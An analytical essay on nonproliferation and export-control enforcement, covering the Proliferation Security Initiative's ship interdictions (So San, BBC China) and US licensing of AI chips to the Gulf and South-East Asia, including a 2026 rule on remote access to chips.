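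These cases show that networks could still register companies, open bank accounts and move goods in Malaysia and the UAE more than a decade after the laws passed. They do not prove that the laws failed, because investigators look hardest at ports they already distrust, and nobody knows how much more smuggling there would have been without controls. Most of the known cases came from American or UN investigations, which suggests that Malaysian and Emirati agencies were better at acting on information from abroad than at finding smugglers themselves.

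Part of the reason is that these governments disagree with Washington about which trade is illegal. Malaysian ministers have said they recognise only UN sanctions, not those one country imposes alone. A Malaysian officer may therefore have good grounds to stop centrifuge parts for Iran but none to stop an ordinary American chip, unless Malaysia's own list covers it. A government can narrow this gap with its own laws. In July 2025, Malaysia used its Strategic Trade Act to require permits for exports of American AI chips.

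### Foreign banks and trade with Russia

The campaign to keep technology from Russia after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 relied less on local export control laws. As Western governments restricted sales, exports through third countries jumped. Chip exports from the Emirates to Russia rose from about $1.6 million in 2021 to $24 million in 2022, and those from Kazakhstan from about $12,000 to $3.7 million. American and European officials toured the region to complain, Turkey stopped the transit of sanctioned goods in March 2023, and Kazakhstan began tracking cargo electronically the next month. On 22 December 2023 President Biden threatened to cut off foreign banks from the American financial system if they handled significant payments for Russia's military industry, even if they did not know what the payments were for. Turkish banks began to delay or refuse Russian payments,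 and Turkey's exports to Russia in the first quarter of 2024 were about a third lower than a year earlier. This did not require Turkish customs to inspect more cargo. But banks see invoices rather than goods, so many avoided the risk by refusing payments for ordinary trade as well, and the fall in total exports is therefore weak evidence of how many chips still got through.

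## Intercepting shipments: the Proliferation Security Initiative

When licences, customs checks and banks have failed to stop a cargo, a government can still try to stop the ship. On 9 December 2002 the Spanish frigate *Navarra* intercepted the freighter *So San* in the Arabian Sea at the request of the United States, whose intelligence services had followed it from North Korea. The freighter tried to avoid being boarded, so Spanish special forces came down ropes from helicopters. Under sacks of cement they found 15 short-range missiles with conventional warheads and 23 containers of nitric acid, an oxidiser for rocket fuel, according to Ahlström's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2005). Two days later Yemen announced that it had bought the missiles under a 1999 contract. The United States let the ship go, and it reached Yemen on 14 December.

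The Spanish had good grounds for boarding the *So San* but none for keeping its cargo. Interdiction means stopping and searching a shipment on its way and seizing it if warranted, so it needs grounds for both the search and the seizure. A warship may board a vessel that appears to have no nationality. North Korea's register contained no ship called the *So San*, and accounts differ on whether it was flying the flag of Cambodia, where Ahlström says it was registered. But Spain or the United States could keep the missiles only if the sale had broken a law, and no treaty banned trade in ballistic missiles.

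*The Proliferation Security Initiative* (Joseph, 2004) cites sceptics who suspected that Washington released the ship because it needed Yemen's help as it prepared to invade Iraq. That need may have made the decision easier, but the legal explanation seems sufficient on its own. Vice-President Dick Cheney did at least get Yemen's president to repeat a promise not to buy more North Korean missiles.

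### What the initiative added

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in Kraków on 31 May 2003. The United States began it with Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Poland, Portugal and Spain. That September the 11 governments published a Statement of Interdiction Principles. A government that endorses the statement promises not to help transport weapons of mass destruction, missiles or related materials to or from "states or non-state actors of proliferation concern". It also agrees to share information quickly, strengthen its own laws, search its own ships when it has good reason, and "seriously consider" letting other countries search them.

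The initiative is not legally binding, so France, for example, can refuse a US request to help stop a ship. It has no treaty, secretariat or budget. Military, police, intelligence and legal officials from a smaller group of members (21 countries in 2018) meet as the Operational Experts Group to plan exercises. Members held more than 85 exercises and workshops between 2003 and 2018, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) At a Glance* (2022). These events let customs officers, naval commanders and government lawyers learn in advance whom to call and what each is allowed to do.

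The founders did not define "related materials", so they could judge a dual-use item by its buyer. An ordinary shipment of AI chips would still fall outside the principles, which concern weapons of mass destruction and their delivery systems.

The Proliferation Security Initiative's *Endorsing States List* (2024) lists 116 states, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, where the Khan network made and relabelled its centrifuge parts. China, India, Indonesia and Pakistan are not on it. Russia joined in May 2004 after long doubts about the initiative's legality, but is no longer on the list.

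Because the initiative gave nobody new legal powers, Joseph concludes that it would have made no difference to the *So San*. He is probably right, since Yemen could still have claimed the missiles and no treaty would have barred it from doing so. The initiative was better suited to shipments that were already illegal under some country's law, where the difficulty was finding a government with jurisdiction and persuading it to act in time.

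### Port, sea and air

A ship is easiest to stop in port. It has to obey local law there, so customs officers can search it without asking the country where it is registered. They can keep the cargo if it breaks local law, which is one reason the United States wanted transit states to pass export controls. American officials also recommended the "broken tail light" approach, which means using a minor violation to stop a ship suspected of something worse, as police do with cars. In August 2003, for example, Taiwanese officers used a technical customs violation to board a North Korean freighter in port. They seized 158 barrels of phosphorus pentasulphide, which can be used to make chemical weapons. Governments also need no foreign consent to seize AI servers on their own territory, like those Malaysia seized in 2026.

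Territorial waters extend up to 12 nautical miles from the coast. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through them, so they may cross without interference unless they threaten the coastal state's peace, good order or security. Lawyers can argue about whether a missile being shipped to a distant country threatens the state whose waters it crosses. A government has more power over a ship entering or leaving its ports than over one passing through. In the next 12 miles, called the contiguous zone, the coastal state may act to prevent or punish customs offences in its own territory, but it does not have general police powers. The principles encourage endorsing states to stop suspect ships in both areas but cannot expand their legal powers to do so.

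On the high seas, normally only a ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, has authority over it. Another country's navy needs that state's permission to board, unless the ship has no nationality or another exception applies, such as piracy. The owner can also make a search possible by ordering the ship into a port. Warships and government ships on non-commercial service are immune from searches, so a state can avoid searches by carrying goods on these ships.

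The United States sought broader powers from the UN Security Council. Early American drafts of Resolution 1540, the 2004 resolution that made export controls compulsory, called on states to interdict suspect shipments. China objected, and the final text called only for "cooperative action" against trafficking, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2018). Later resolutions on North Korea went further, but they still called for the flag state's consent to inspections on the high seas.

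A government can refuse to let a suspect aircraft cross its territory or require it to land for inspection, but it has no such power over an aircraft that stays above international waters. The Congressional Research Service points out that the initiative does not cover government transport, so it could not have stopped a Pakistani military plane that reportedly collected missile parts from North Korea in 2002. Countries along the route could still have refused to let the plane cross their airspace.

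### A two-hour deadline

Many shipowners register their vessels in countries such as Panama or Liberia to save on taxes and wages or to avoid stricter rules. A country that registers thousands of foreign-owned ships may know little about their cargo, and may have no official on duty if the United States asks to board one on a weekend. The United States therefore negotiated agreements that set out how it would ask to board a ship and how quickly the country of registration had to answer.

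It has signed 11 of these boarding agreements:

- Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama in 2004;
- Belize, Croatia and Cyprus in 2005;
- Malta and Mongolia in 2007;
- the Bahamas in 2008;
- Antigua and Barbuda, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in 2010.

The US ship-boarding agreements typically give the flag state two hours to refuse. In four of the first seven agreements, silence for two or four hours counted as permission, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Proliferation Security Initiative* (2007). This default matters more than the deadline, because a registry that wants to avoid offending anyone can let the Americans board without saying yes.

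Suppose American intelligence learns at noon that a freighter is carrying steel tubes for a centrifuge. The ship is 60 nautical miles from the nearest territorial waters and sailing toward them at 15 knots. Officials spend an hour confirming where it is registered and deciding how much of their evidence they can reveal. At 1 p.m. they send the request to the flag state, whose agreement treats two hours of silence as consent. If nobody has answered by 3 p.m., an American warship may send a boarding party. The freighter is then 15 nautical miles from territorial waters and would reach them at 4 p.m. Under a four-hour deadline, the Americans would have to wait until 5 p.m., when the ship could already be in port and they would need the coastal state's help.

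The boarding party checks the ship's papers, questions the crew and opens the containers it can reach. If it finds the tubes, Washington may have to contact the flag state again, because permission to search may not include permission to seize. The flag state might let the Americans take the tubes or agree to send the ship to a port where local law forbids the shipment. A port is also more practical because stacked 40-foot containers are hard to unload at sea.

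In 2011, the United States suspected that the *Light*, a ship registered in Belize, was carrying missile technology from North Korea to Myanmar. CSIS's *Counterproliferation Strategy & the Proliferation Security Initiative* recounts that Belize gave permission to board, but the North Korean crew refused to let the Americans on. An American destroyer followed the *Light* until it turned back. This stopped the delivery, as intended, but nobody outside North Korea could confirm what was on board.

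By 2007, the agreements and the initiative's core supporters together covered perhaps 70 per cent of the world's merchant fleet by tonnage. That figure overstates how difficult smuggling had become, because a smuggler needs only one ship and can choose one registered in North Korea, Iran or another country that has made no promises.

### The *BBC China*

The Khan network's cargo for Libya travelled on a ship whose owner was willing to help the authorities. The CIA and MI6 had been watching the network for years and had informants in it. In August 2003 centrifuge parts from the Malaysian factory reached Dubai, where Khan's associates relabelled and loaded them onto the *BBC China*. The ship sailed around Arabia and through the Suez Canal, where traffic moves slowly under close supervision, so the agencies could be sure where it was.

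After the ship left the canal, Washington asked its German owner to divert it to Taranto, in southern Italy. The owner agreed, which avoided a boarding at sea and a dispute with the flag state over the cargo. In early October, officials in Taranto searched the ship and removed five containers of centrifuge parts. The *BBC China* then continued its voyage. The International Atomic Energy Agency later reported that the search had missed another container of centrifuge parts, which reached Libya in March 2004.

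Bush administration officials presented the seizure as a triumph for the initiative, which was then four months old. Germany and Italy were founding members and had just agreed to the interdiction principles. But John Wolf, then assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, said the seizure was a separate operation. *Interdiction Initiative Successes Assessed* (Boese, 2008) reports that foreign officials who knew about the seizure agreed, tracing it to work that had begun before the initiative.

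Wolf's account is more convincing. The hardest part was learning which containers on which ship held the parts, and the intelligence agencies learned this by spying on Khan for years. The initiative may have made German and Italian officials quicker to help, but both countries were American allies and would probably have agreed anyway. The case shows that interdiction can work very well with good intelligence and a cooperative shipowner, but it provides much less evidence of what the initiative contributed.

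The effect on Libya is also disputed. Libya had approached Britain in March 2003, around the start of the Iraq war, to discuss giving up its weapons programmes. The talks were about seven months old when the ship reached Taranto. Later in October Libya let American and British experts visit some of its sites for the first time, and on 19 December it announced that it would disarm.

Officials who credit the seizure argue that Libya had been stalling until it saw how much its opponents knew. Those who give more weight to diplomacy point out that Libya had spent years trying to end its isolation. It had handed over two suspects in the Lockerbie airliner bombing in 1999 and agreed in 2003 to compensate the victims' families, and it still wanted US sanctions lifted. The talks began before the seizure, so the seizure can't explain why Libya opened them, but it probably explains why the inspections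 began when they did. It also made a partial confession much riskier, because Libya could no longer hope to hide its centrifuge programme. The Congressional Research Service cites a report that the Americans timed the operation to encourage Libya to disarm.

### Five cases

At a conference for the initiative's fifth anniversary in May 2008, American officials described five other successes but did not name the countries that had acted.

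| Date | Cargo and destination | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| February 2005 | Coolers for Iran that could serve a heavy-water reactor | A European government refused an export licence after an American tip-off |
| November 2006 | Chromium-nickel steel plates for Iran that could go into missiles | A third country stopped the plates and returned them |
| February 2007 | American vibration and humidity test equipment for Syria | Port authorities inspected and seized it |
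| April 2007 | Sodium perchlorate for Iran, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel | An Asian government sent it back after the shipment was diverted to its port |
| June 2007 | Suspected missile cargo on a planned Syrian flight to and from North Korea | A country refused to let the plane fly over |

None of these cases required anyone to board a ship at sea, despite the initiative's reputation for dramatic naval operations. Boese also notes that four of the five transfers broke national law or Security Council resolutions, so the governments might have stopped them without the initiative.

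That is a fair doubt, but a law does not guarantee that it will be enforced. The tip-off about the coolers gave the European government a reason to examine one company's application more closely, and a similar warning preceded the refused flight. But the United States was exchanging such warnings with its allies long before 2003, as its protests over Pakistan's centrifuge parts in the 1970s show. To credit the initiative, we would need evidence that it made the warnings more frequent or the recipients more responsive, and the five summaries contain none.

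Officials' totals are even harder to interpret. In May 2005 Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice announced 11 successful interdictions in nine months. By July 2006 the State Department's senior arms control official claimed more than 30, and CSIS cites a 2009 figure of at least 50. Officials published almost no details because they feared exposing their sources, and members kept some operations secret from one another. One American official said at a briefing in 2008 that success meant "you stop anything from going to a proliferation destination". By that definition, an ordinary licence refusal counts as a success for the initiative even if it would have happened without it.

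A more useful measure would be the share of illegal shipments that governments caught, but nobody knows how many shipments smugglers sent. Thirty interdictions in three years is ten a year, which would be impressive if smugglers sent 20 shipments a year and negligible if they sent 1,000.

For comparison, the Arms Control Association's 2007 critique cited a Stanford database that recorded an average of 65.5 nuclear trafficking incidents a year. This comparison doesn't show that the initiative was catching too little, because such databases mostly record lost, stolen or smuggled radioactive material, often in small amounts, whereas the initiative was mainly trying to stop equipment for missile and nuclear programmes.

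The Government Accountability Office recommended in 2006 that the State and Defense departments develop indicators of the initiative's results, and in 2012 it was still asking for better ones. A count of officials trained or exercises held would be easy to produce but would not show whether Iran or North Korea found it harder to buy parts.

### Critics and defenders

China argued that dialogue was a better way to prevent proliferation than force, and it questioned whether interdictions were legal. It also had a bad past experience with American intelligence. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran, but inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none.

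Indonesia and Malaysia also stayed out, despite American pressure. Both countries border the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping lanes, and are protective of their authority there. Some governments in the region feared that the United States wanted to weaken the right of innocent passage, and some did not want voters to think they took orders from Washington. Malaysia sent observers to a Japanese exercise in 2007 and endorsed the principles in 2014, but Indonesia has never endorsed them.

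The initiative's defenders reply that its members have promised to follow existing law and that each decides for itself whether to join an operation. This answers the legal objection to the principles as written. The critics had better reason to worry about an early suggestion by John Bolton, the American official who led the initiative, that a general right of self-defence could justify boarding ships in international waters. The other members did not endorse this, and Joseph reports that Bolton did not repeat it.

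Critics also accused the initiative of double standards. Its members concentrated on Iran, North Korea and Syria, and Bolton said they were not trying to deal with every country that had nuclear weapons outside the treaties. Joseph defends this selectivity, arguing that a voluntary group may pursue the most dangerous cases first. The argument works for North Korea but is weaker for Pakistan, from which Khan had supplied both Iran and North Korea. A policy of watching only hostile states could therefore miss one of their most important suppliers.

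American officials said that critics should judge the initiative by its members' growing ability to act together rather than by the number of interdictions. Its supporters can reasonably say that flag states have become more used to receiving and granting requests to board their ships. The initiative is also cheap enough that its exercises would be worth the money if they helped to stop even one important shipment. For fiscal 2017, Congress allowed the Pentagon to spend $4 million on it from a larger threat-reduction programme, although other agencies also paid for some of its activities.

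But countries can cooperate without joining. In April 2018 Indonesia detained the *Wise Honest*, a North Korean ship carrying 25,500 tons of coal in violation of UN sanctions, after another country told it where the coal was going. CSIS concludes from this and similar cases that the initiative is now mainly a forum where experts exchange methods. Indonesia's action shows that good information and a binding UN ban can be enough to stop a ship. China's absence from the initiative is harder to make up for, because it borders North Korea and its companies sell many of the goods that Iran and North Korea want.

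### Exercises and boardings since 2025

The initiative is still active. In December 2025 experts from 26 countries took part in Exercise Pacific Shield in Tokyo, according to the Proliferation Security Initiative's *APER Joint Statement* (2025). Japanese, Australian, South Korean and American forces practised at sea, while Japanese customs officers, police and coast guards rehearsed a port inspection. France hosted another exercise the same year, and New Zealand agreed to host one in 2026.

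The revival of UN sanctions on Iran in September 2025 gave the initiative's members a stronger legal basis for stopping Iranian cargo. On 2 October 2026, during the American war with Iran, participating states promised to share intelligence faster and to stop weapons technology from entering or leaving Iran, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US, partners tighten efforts to block weapons transfers to Iran*. The Egyptian outlet Vetogate's *56 states pledge to deny Iran materials* (2026) counted 56 signatories, slightly less than half of the membership. Their statement is good evidence of political support but does not show how many of them would stop a ship.

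The best-known recent boarding seems to have been an American operation in November 2025. Special forces boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean on its way from China to Iran, according to Faucon and Seligman's *U.S. Forces Raid Ship, Seize Cargo Headed to Iran from China* (2025). They seized and later destroyed dual-use goods meant for companies that buy for Iran's missile programme. The cargo reportedly included spectrometers and gyroscopes, which can help make guided missiles more accurate (The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Intercepts Ship Carrying Chinese Missile Components to Iran* (2025)). Published accounts describe a special forces raid rather than an action under the initiative.

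European governments have also become more willing to board ships for other reasons. On 4 December 2026 France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed to step up boardings of Russia's "shadow fleet", the tankers that carry its oil despite Western sanctions, according to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026). A tanker is much easier to find than a few crates of missile gyroscopes, so a navy that can enforce an oil embargo may still miss them.

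## Licensing AI chips by country and by user

A navy cannot stop a Chinese company from renting computing power in Malaysia, because only data crosses the sea. Smuggled chips are also hard to intercept, since a server worth several hundred thousand dollars fits in the hold of an ordinary airliner. The United States has therefore relied mainly on licences, which let it refuse a sale before the chips leave the manufacturer. Since 2023 it has required licences based on the chips' destination and buyer. In November 2026 it added a requirement based on who uses the chips over the internet.

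### Licences for the Gulf and for Chinese companies abroad

The controls of October 2022 applied mainly to advanced chips going to China. A year later BIS extended the licence requirement to more than 40 other countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam, because it feared that traders there would send chips on to China. From 17 November 2023 suppliers also needed a licence to sell the chips to any company headquartered in China, even for an office in Paris.

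Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the 2023 list, so their own companies could still buy chips freely. Renting out access to the chips was legal almost everywhere. BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore rent a Malaysian company's server in Kuala Lumpur even if it could not buy one there. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers.

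The United States at first offered approved foreign data centres faster access to chips, under a scheme that BIS announced in September 2024 (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). BIS would examine each operator's security and customers, and could ask the host government for assurances. Data centres in countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could not apply.

### The Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration went much further with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for favoured buyers. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could have kept buying with few limits. China and other embargoed countries would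 have got almost nothing. Most other countries, including the Emirates, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, would have faced a cap.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. Each capped country could import 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, enough for about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government could double its cap by making a security agreement with the United States. Approved data centre companies would have their own allocations, and BIS said their chips would no longer count against the host country's cap. Both governments and companies therefore had a reason to meet American conditions, as neutral countries had under section 5(k) in the 1980s.

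The caps offended friendly governments. The European Commission complained that the favoured 18 included some EU members but not others, such as Poland. China's commerce ministry called the rule a violation of international trade rules, and Nvidia argued that it would send customers to Chinese suppliers. Exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May, as Export Compliance Daily noted. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule and would repeal it, partly because the rule treated dozens of friendly countries as second-tier.

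The caps never took effect, so nobody can tell how well they would have kept chips from China. But under the rule, a capped country like Malaysia could at least see how many chips to expect and what it had to do to get more. For 18 months after May 2025, no published terms replaced the rule, and governments had to ask Washington what it wanted.

### Chips for the Emirates

The Emirates had been bargaining since 2023, when they came under the licence requirement. Their leading AI company, G42, used Huawei equipment and had invested in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, it sold those investments and agreed to remove the Chinese equipment. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under a security agreement that both governments supported.

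President Trump announced a much larger bargain in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The United States and the Emirates planned a data centre campus using five gigawatts of electricity, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Reuters reported that, under the draft terms, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there. In return, the Emirates promised to bring their national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent diversion. They also agreed to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the Emirates.

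American officials approved the chips slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. Each GB300 counts for at least 40,000 TPP, so this one approval covered at least 1.4 billion TPP, nearly twice the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for the country.

G42's break with Huawei is the best evidence that the pressure worked, because the company gave up equipment and investments before it received most of the chips. The later terms are harder to judge. Emirati money for American data centres does nothing to keep chips out of China, and officials who want the money have a reason to be lenient about security. But the sales need repeated approvals, so the US government can withhold the next batch if chips from the last one go missing.

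### Malaysia's permits

Malaysian companies did not need American licences for AI chips in 2025, so Washington could not offer or withhold them as leverage. It could only threaten to require them. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers, thought to contain Nvidia chips, that had gone on to Malaysia. In March Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his government to track every shipment of Nvidia chips into the country. On 4 July Bloomberg reported that American officials had drafted a licence requirement for Malaysia and Thailand.

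Ten days later Malaysia began requiring permits under its Strategic Trade Act to export, tranship or send through the country any high-performance AI chip of American origin. Companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Given the timing, American pressure is the most likely explanation. BIS did not issue its own requirement for another 16 months. The Malaysian rule may have helped delay it, although the United States also had other reasons to wait, including its trade talks with China.

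The permits cover only chips that leave Malaysia. Teoh (2026) reports in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips and that data centres there do not have to disclose who uses them. The rule therefore did not apply to a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia.

Malaysian customs officers have enforced the permit requirement. On 15 October 2026 they inspected a shipment in the free trade zone of the country's main airport and found 30 servers with AI chips, worth about 50 million ringgit, or $12.2 million. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports that the shipper had declared them as electrical components and had no permit to send them on to another Asian country. Officials linked the servers to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts, including one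 in June, when they seized 72 servers in the same free trade zone.

Shipments like these, with a false label and a stop in a free zone, passed easily through Dubai on their way to Libya. Malaysia's willingness to search for them is a real change. But a syndicate tried the same airport again after losing 72 servers, so it presumably expected most of its shipments to get through.

### Chinese-owned companies abroad

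When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, it accidentally put the November 2023 licence requirement for Chinese-owned buyers in doubt. The Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement, for the most powerful chips, into the section of the regulations that contained its new worldwide licence. When BIS then said it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, an exporter in Singapore could reasonably wonder whether it still needed a licence to sell to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary.

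In *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that the licence requirement still applied because it predated the Diffusion Rule. A licence is required if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country.

BIS clarified this more than a year after it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, and it allowed legitimate data centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice". A Chinese company that had bought chips through a subsidiary during that year might have broken the law, but it did not have to stop using them. The guidance also did not address Chinese companies that rented chips.

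### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026, BIS released a rule restricting the renting of AI chips, which took effect three days later. Pressure for tougher controls had been growing over Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that American officials suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive over a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, though the board reinstated him on 23 November. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) also describes the Commerce Department as eager to look tough after reports that it had ignored smuggling.

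BIS, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. One requirement in the rule depends on the country receiving the chips (the country rule), and another depends on the data centre's customers (the user rule).

Under the country rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) cites "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in all five as the reason. The commerce secretary can add countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can still receive chips in the five countries without this licence if the supplier reports the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan's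 *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026).

The user rule applies in every country. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another embargoed country or Macau. In American export law, knowledge includes being aware of a high probability, so a supplier can't avoid the requirement by refusing to ask. BIS decides applications case by case. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos on social media or products in an online shop, because it considers them less of a threat.

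BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export, so the user rule regulates the chips instead. American law treats a change in a product's use or user within a foreign country as a "transfer" that may need a licence. If a Malaysian data centre installs chips for local banks and later rents them to a Chinese AI developer, its owner or operator may need a licence even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that this applies even to an owner who was not party to the original sale. The rule also covers American chips built into a foreign-made server, because no minimum share of American content applies.

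### What 12,000,000 TPP means

BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and Nvidia's newer B200 about 2,250 trillion.

| Chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 = 758.3 |
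| B200 | 2,250 × 16 = 36,000 | 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 = 333.3 |

The user rule therefore allows a data centre to provide Chinese customers with up to 758 H100s or 333 B200s without a licence.

This is a small part of a modern data centre. Nvidia's standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 95 such servers draw up to about one megawatt before cooling. Malaysia's data centres have a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts, and people in the industry told Teoh that about half of it, or roughly 700 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. Some of that must run ordinary websites and storage, which don't need AI chips.

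A customer could still do useful work below the threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with nearly the same arithmetic speed. At that rate 758 H100s would have needed about 153 days, which is slow but possible. Leading developers now use far more computing power, so the threshold would make it very hard to train a competitive new model in one rented data centre.

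### Which data centres need a licence

The country and user rules can apply separately or together, and the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned buyers remains in force. The following examples show how these rules work for new chips.

| Data centre and customers | Licence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian-owned, in Johor, local customers only | Yes | Country rule |
| American-owned, in Johor, local customers only | No | American headquarters, with reporting |
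| American-owned, in Johor, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese AI developer | Yes | User rule |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese AI developer | Yes | User rule |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka, 500 H100s for a Chinese AI developer | No | Below the threshold |
| Japanese-owned, in Osaka, 1,000 H100s for a Chinese shop's recommender system | No | Recommender exemption |
| Chinese-owned, in Osaka, any number | Yes | 2023 requirement |

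An operator might try to stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. BIS therefore adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", which operate as a single system by sharing resources, balancing workloads and copying data. For example, 500 H100s in Johor come to 7.9 million TPP, as do another 500 in Jakarta. Under the user rule, the operator needs no licence for its Chinese customer if the sites are separate, but linking them brings the total to 15.8 million.

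A Chinese company might still rent 500 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. It would struggle to train one large model on them, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly over long distances. It could more easily use them to run a finished model for users or to run many small experiments. Morrison Foerster already advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers.

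Data centres that were already providing more than the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". Licence reviews can take two months or more, so an operator that applies after mid-December may not have an answer in time.

The threat is much stronger against a data centre that is still expanding than against one that has all the chips it needs, though even a finished centre's operator will eventually want newer chips. BIS also faces a legal difficulty with older contracts, because operators can cite its 2009 and 2014 advice. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about the legality of past arrangements contestable.

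The rule also limits how chip designers in the countries that now need licences can show a contract manufacturer that their chips are not restricted. This makes it harder to have a company like TSMC make the kind of AI chips that Nvidia now needs a licence to ship there. Finally, the rule formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

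### The effects so far

Banks reacted before BIS had published anything. On 13 November, with new controls widely expected and the Megaspeed affair in the news, banking executives told Teoh that about half of all financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled and that they expected delays of up to six months. YTL Power, whose data centre business is a partner of Nvidia, lost an eighth of its market value that week, or about 5.5 billion ringgit, as investors wondered how much of its capacity Megaspeed was renting.

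Malaysia has a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud computing attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of approved investment in the first nine months of 2026, 35 per cent of the national total, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. In 2021 data centres attracted only 1.25 billion ringgit. A former manager of a Malaysian project told Mustaffa that up to half of the contracted capacity in South-East Asia "may not happen".

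That estimate probably overstates the damage from the rule. The same man explained that operators had secured the price by reserving far more electricity than they needed. Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects could draw up to 23,500 megawatts at full size, about 17 times the 1,400 in Teoh's report, and much of that capacity might never have been built anyway. A property consultant in Johor, the centre of the boom, said investors had become more selective but had not left.

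Shipments were affected more quickly. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop sending servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) adds that Dell and Supermicro told their customers about the halt, and that it was unclear whether it was temporary. The rule requires only a licence, so a complete halt would also block harmless sales that BIS might approve. Foreign banks similarly refused ordinary Russian payments in 2024. Nvidia has good reason to be careful while officials are investigating one of its partners.

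It is too early to know how much less computing power Chinese companies are getting. Existing data centres can keep serving them during the 90 days, and a halt in new shipments does not remove the chips already in Malaysia. Some Chinese customers may move to countries the country rule does not cover, where a data centre can buy chips freely unless it has reason to expect to pass the threshold.

Malaysia's own policy changed within two weeks. On 10 November the trade minister, Johari Ghani, said his government was not investigating Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, because it had no credible evidence and no foreign government had formally asked it to. By 13 November his ministry was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips brought into Malaysia and, if so, whether legally. The ministry also denied having cleared Megaspeed.

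On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related entities. Malaysia's investment agency then told data centre operators not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. This was a concession from a government whose ministers have said they recognise only UN sanctions. It shows that Malaysia will help enforce an American blacklist at home when a third of its new investment may depend on American chips.

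### Arguments for and against

Washington's main argument for the user rule is consistency. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new name for AI, officials say that renting chips had become a way around the limits on buying them. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, likewise called renting a loophole that China had exploited for years. The argument is hard to dispute, because a model trained on a rented chip is as good as one trained on an owned chip and can be sent back to China over the internet.

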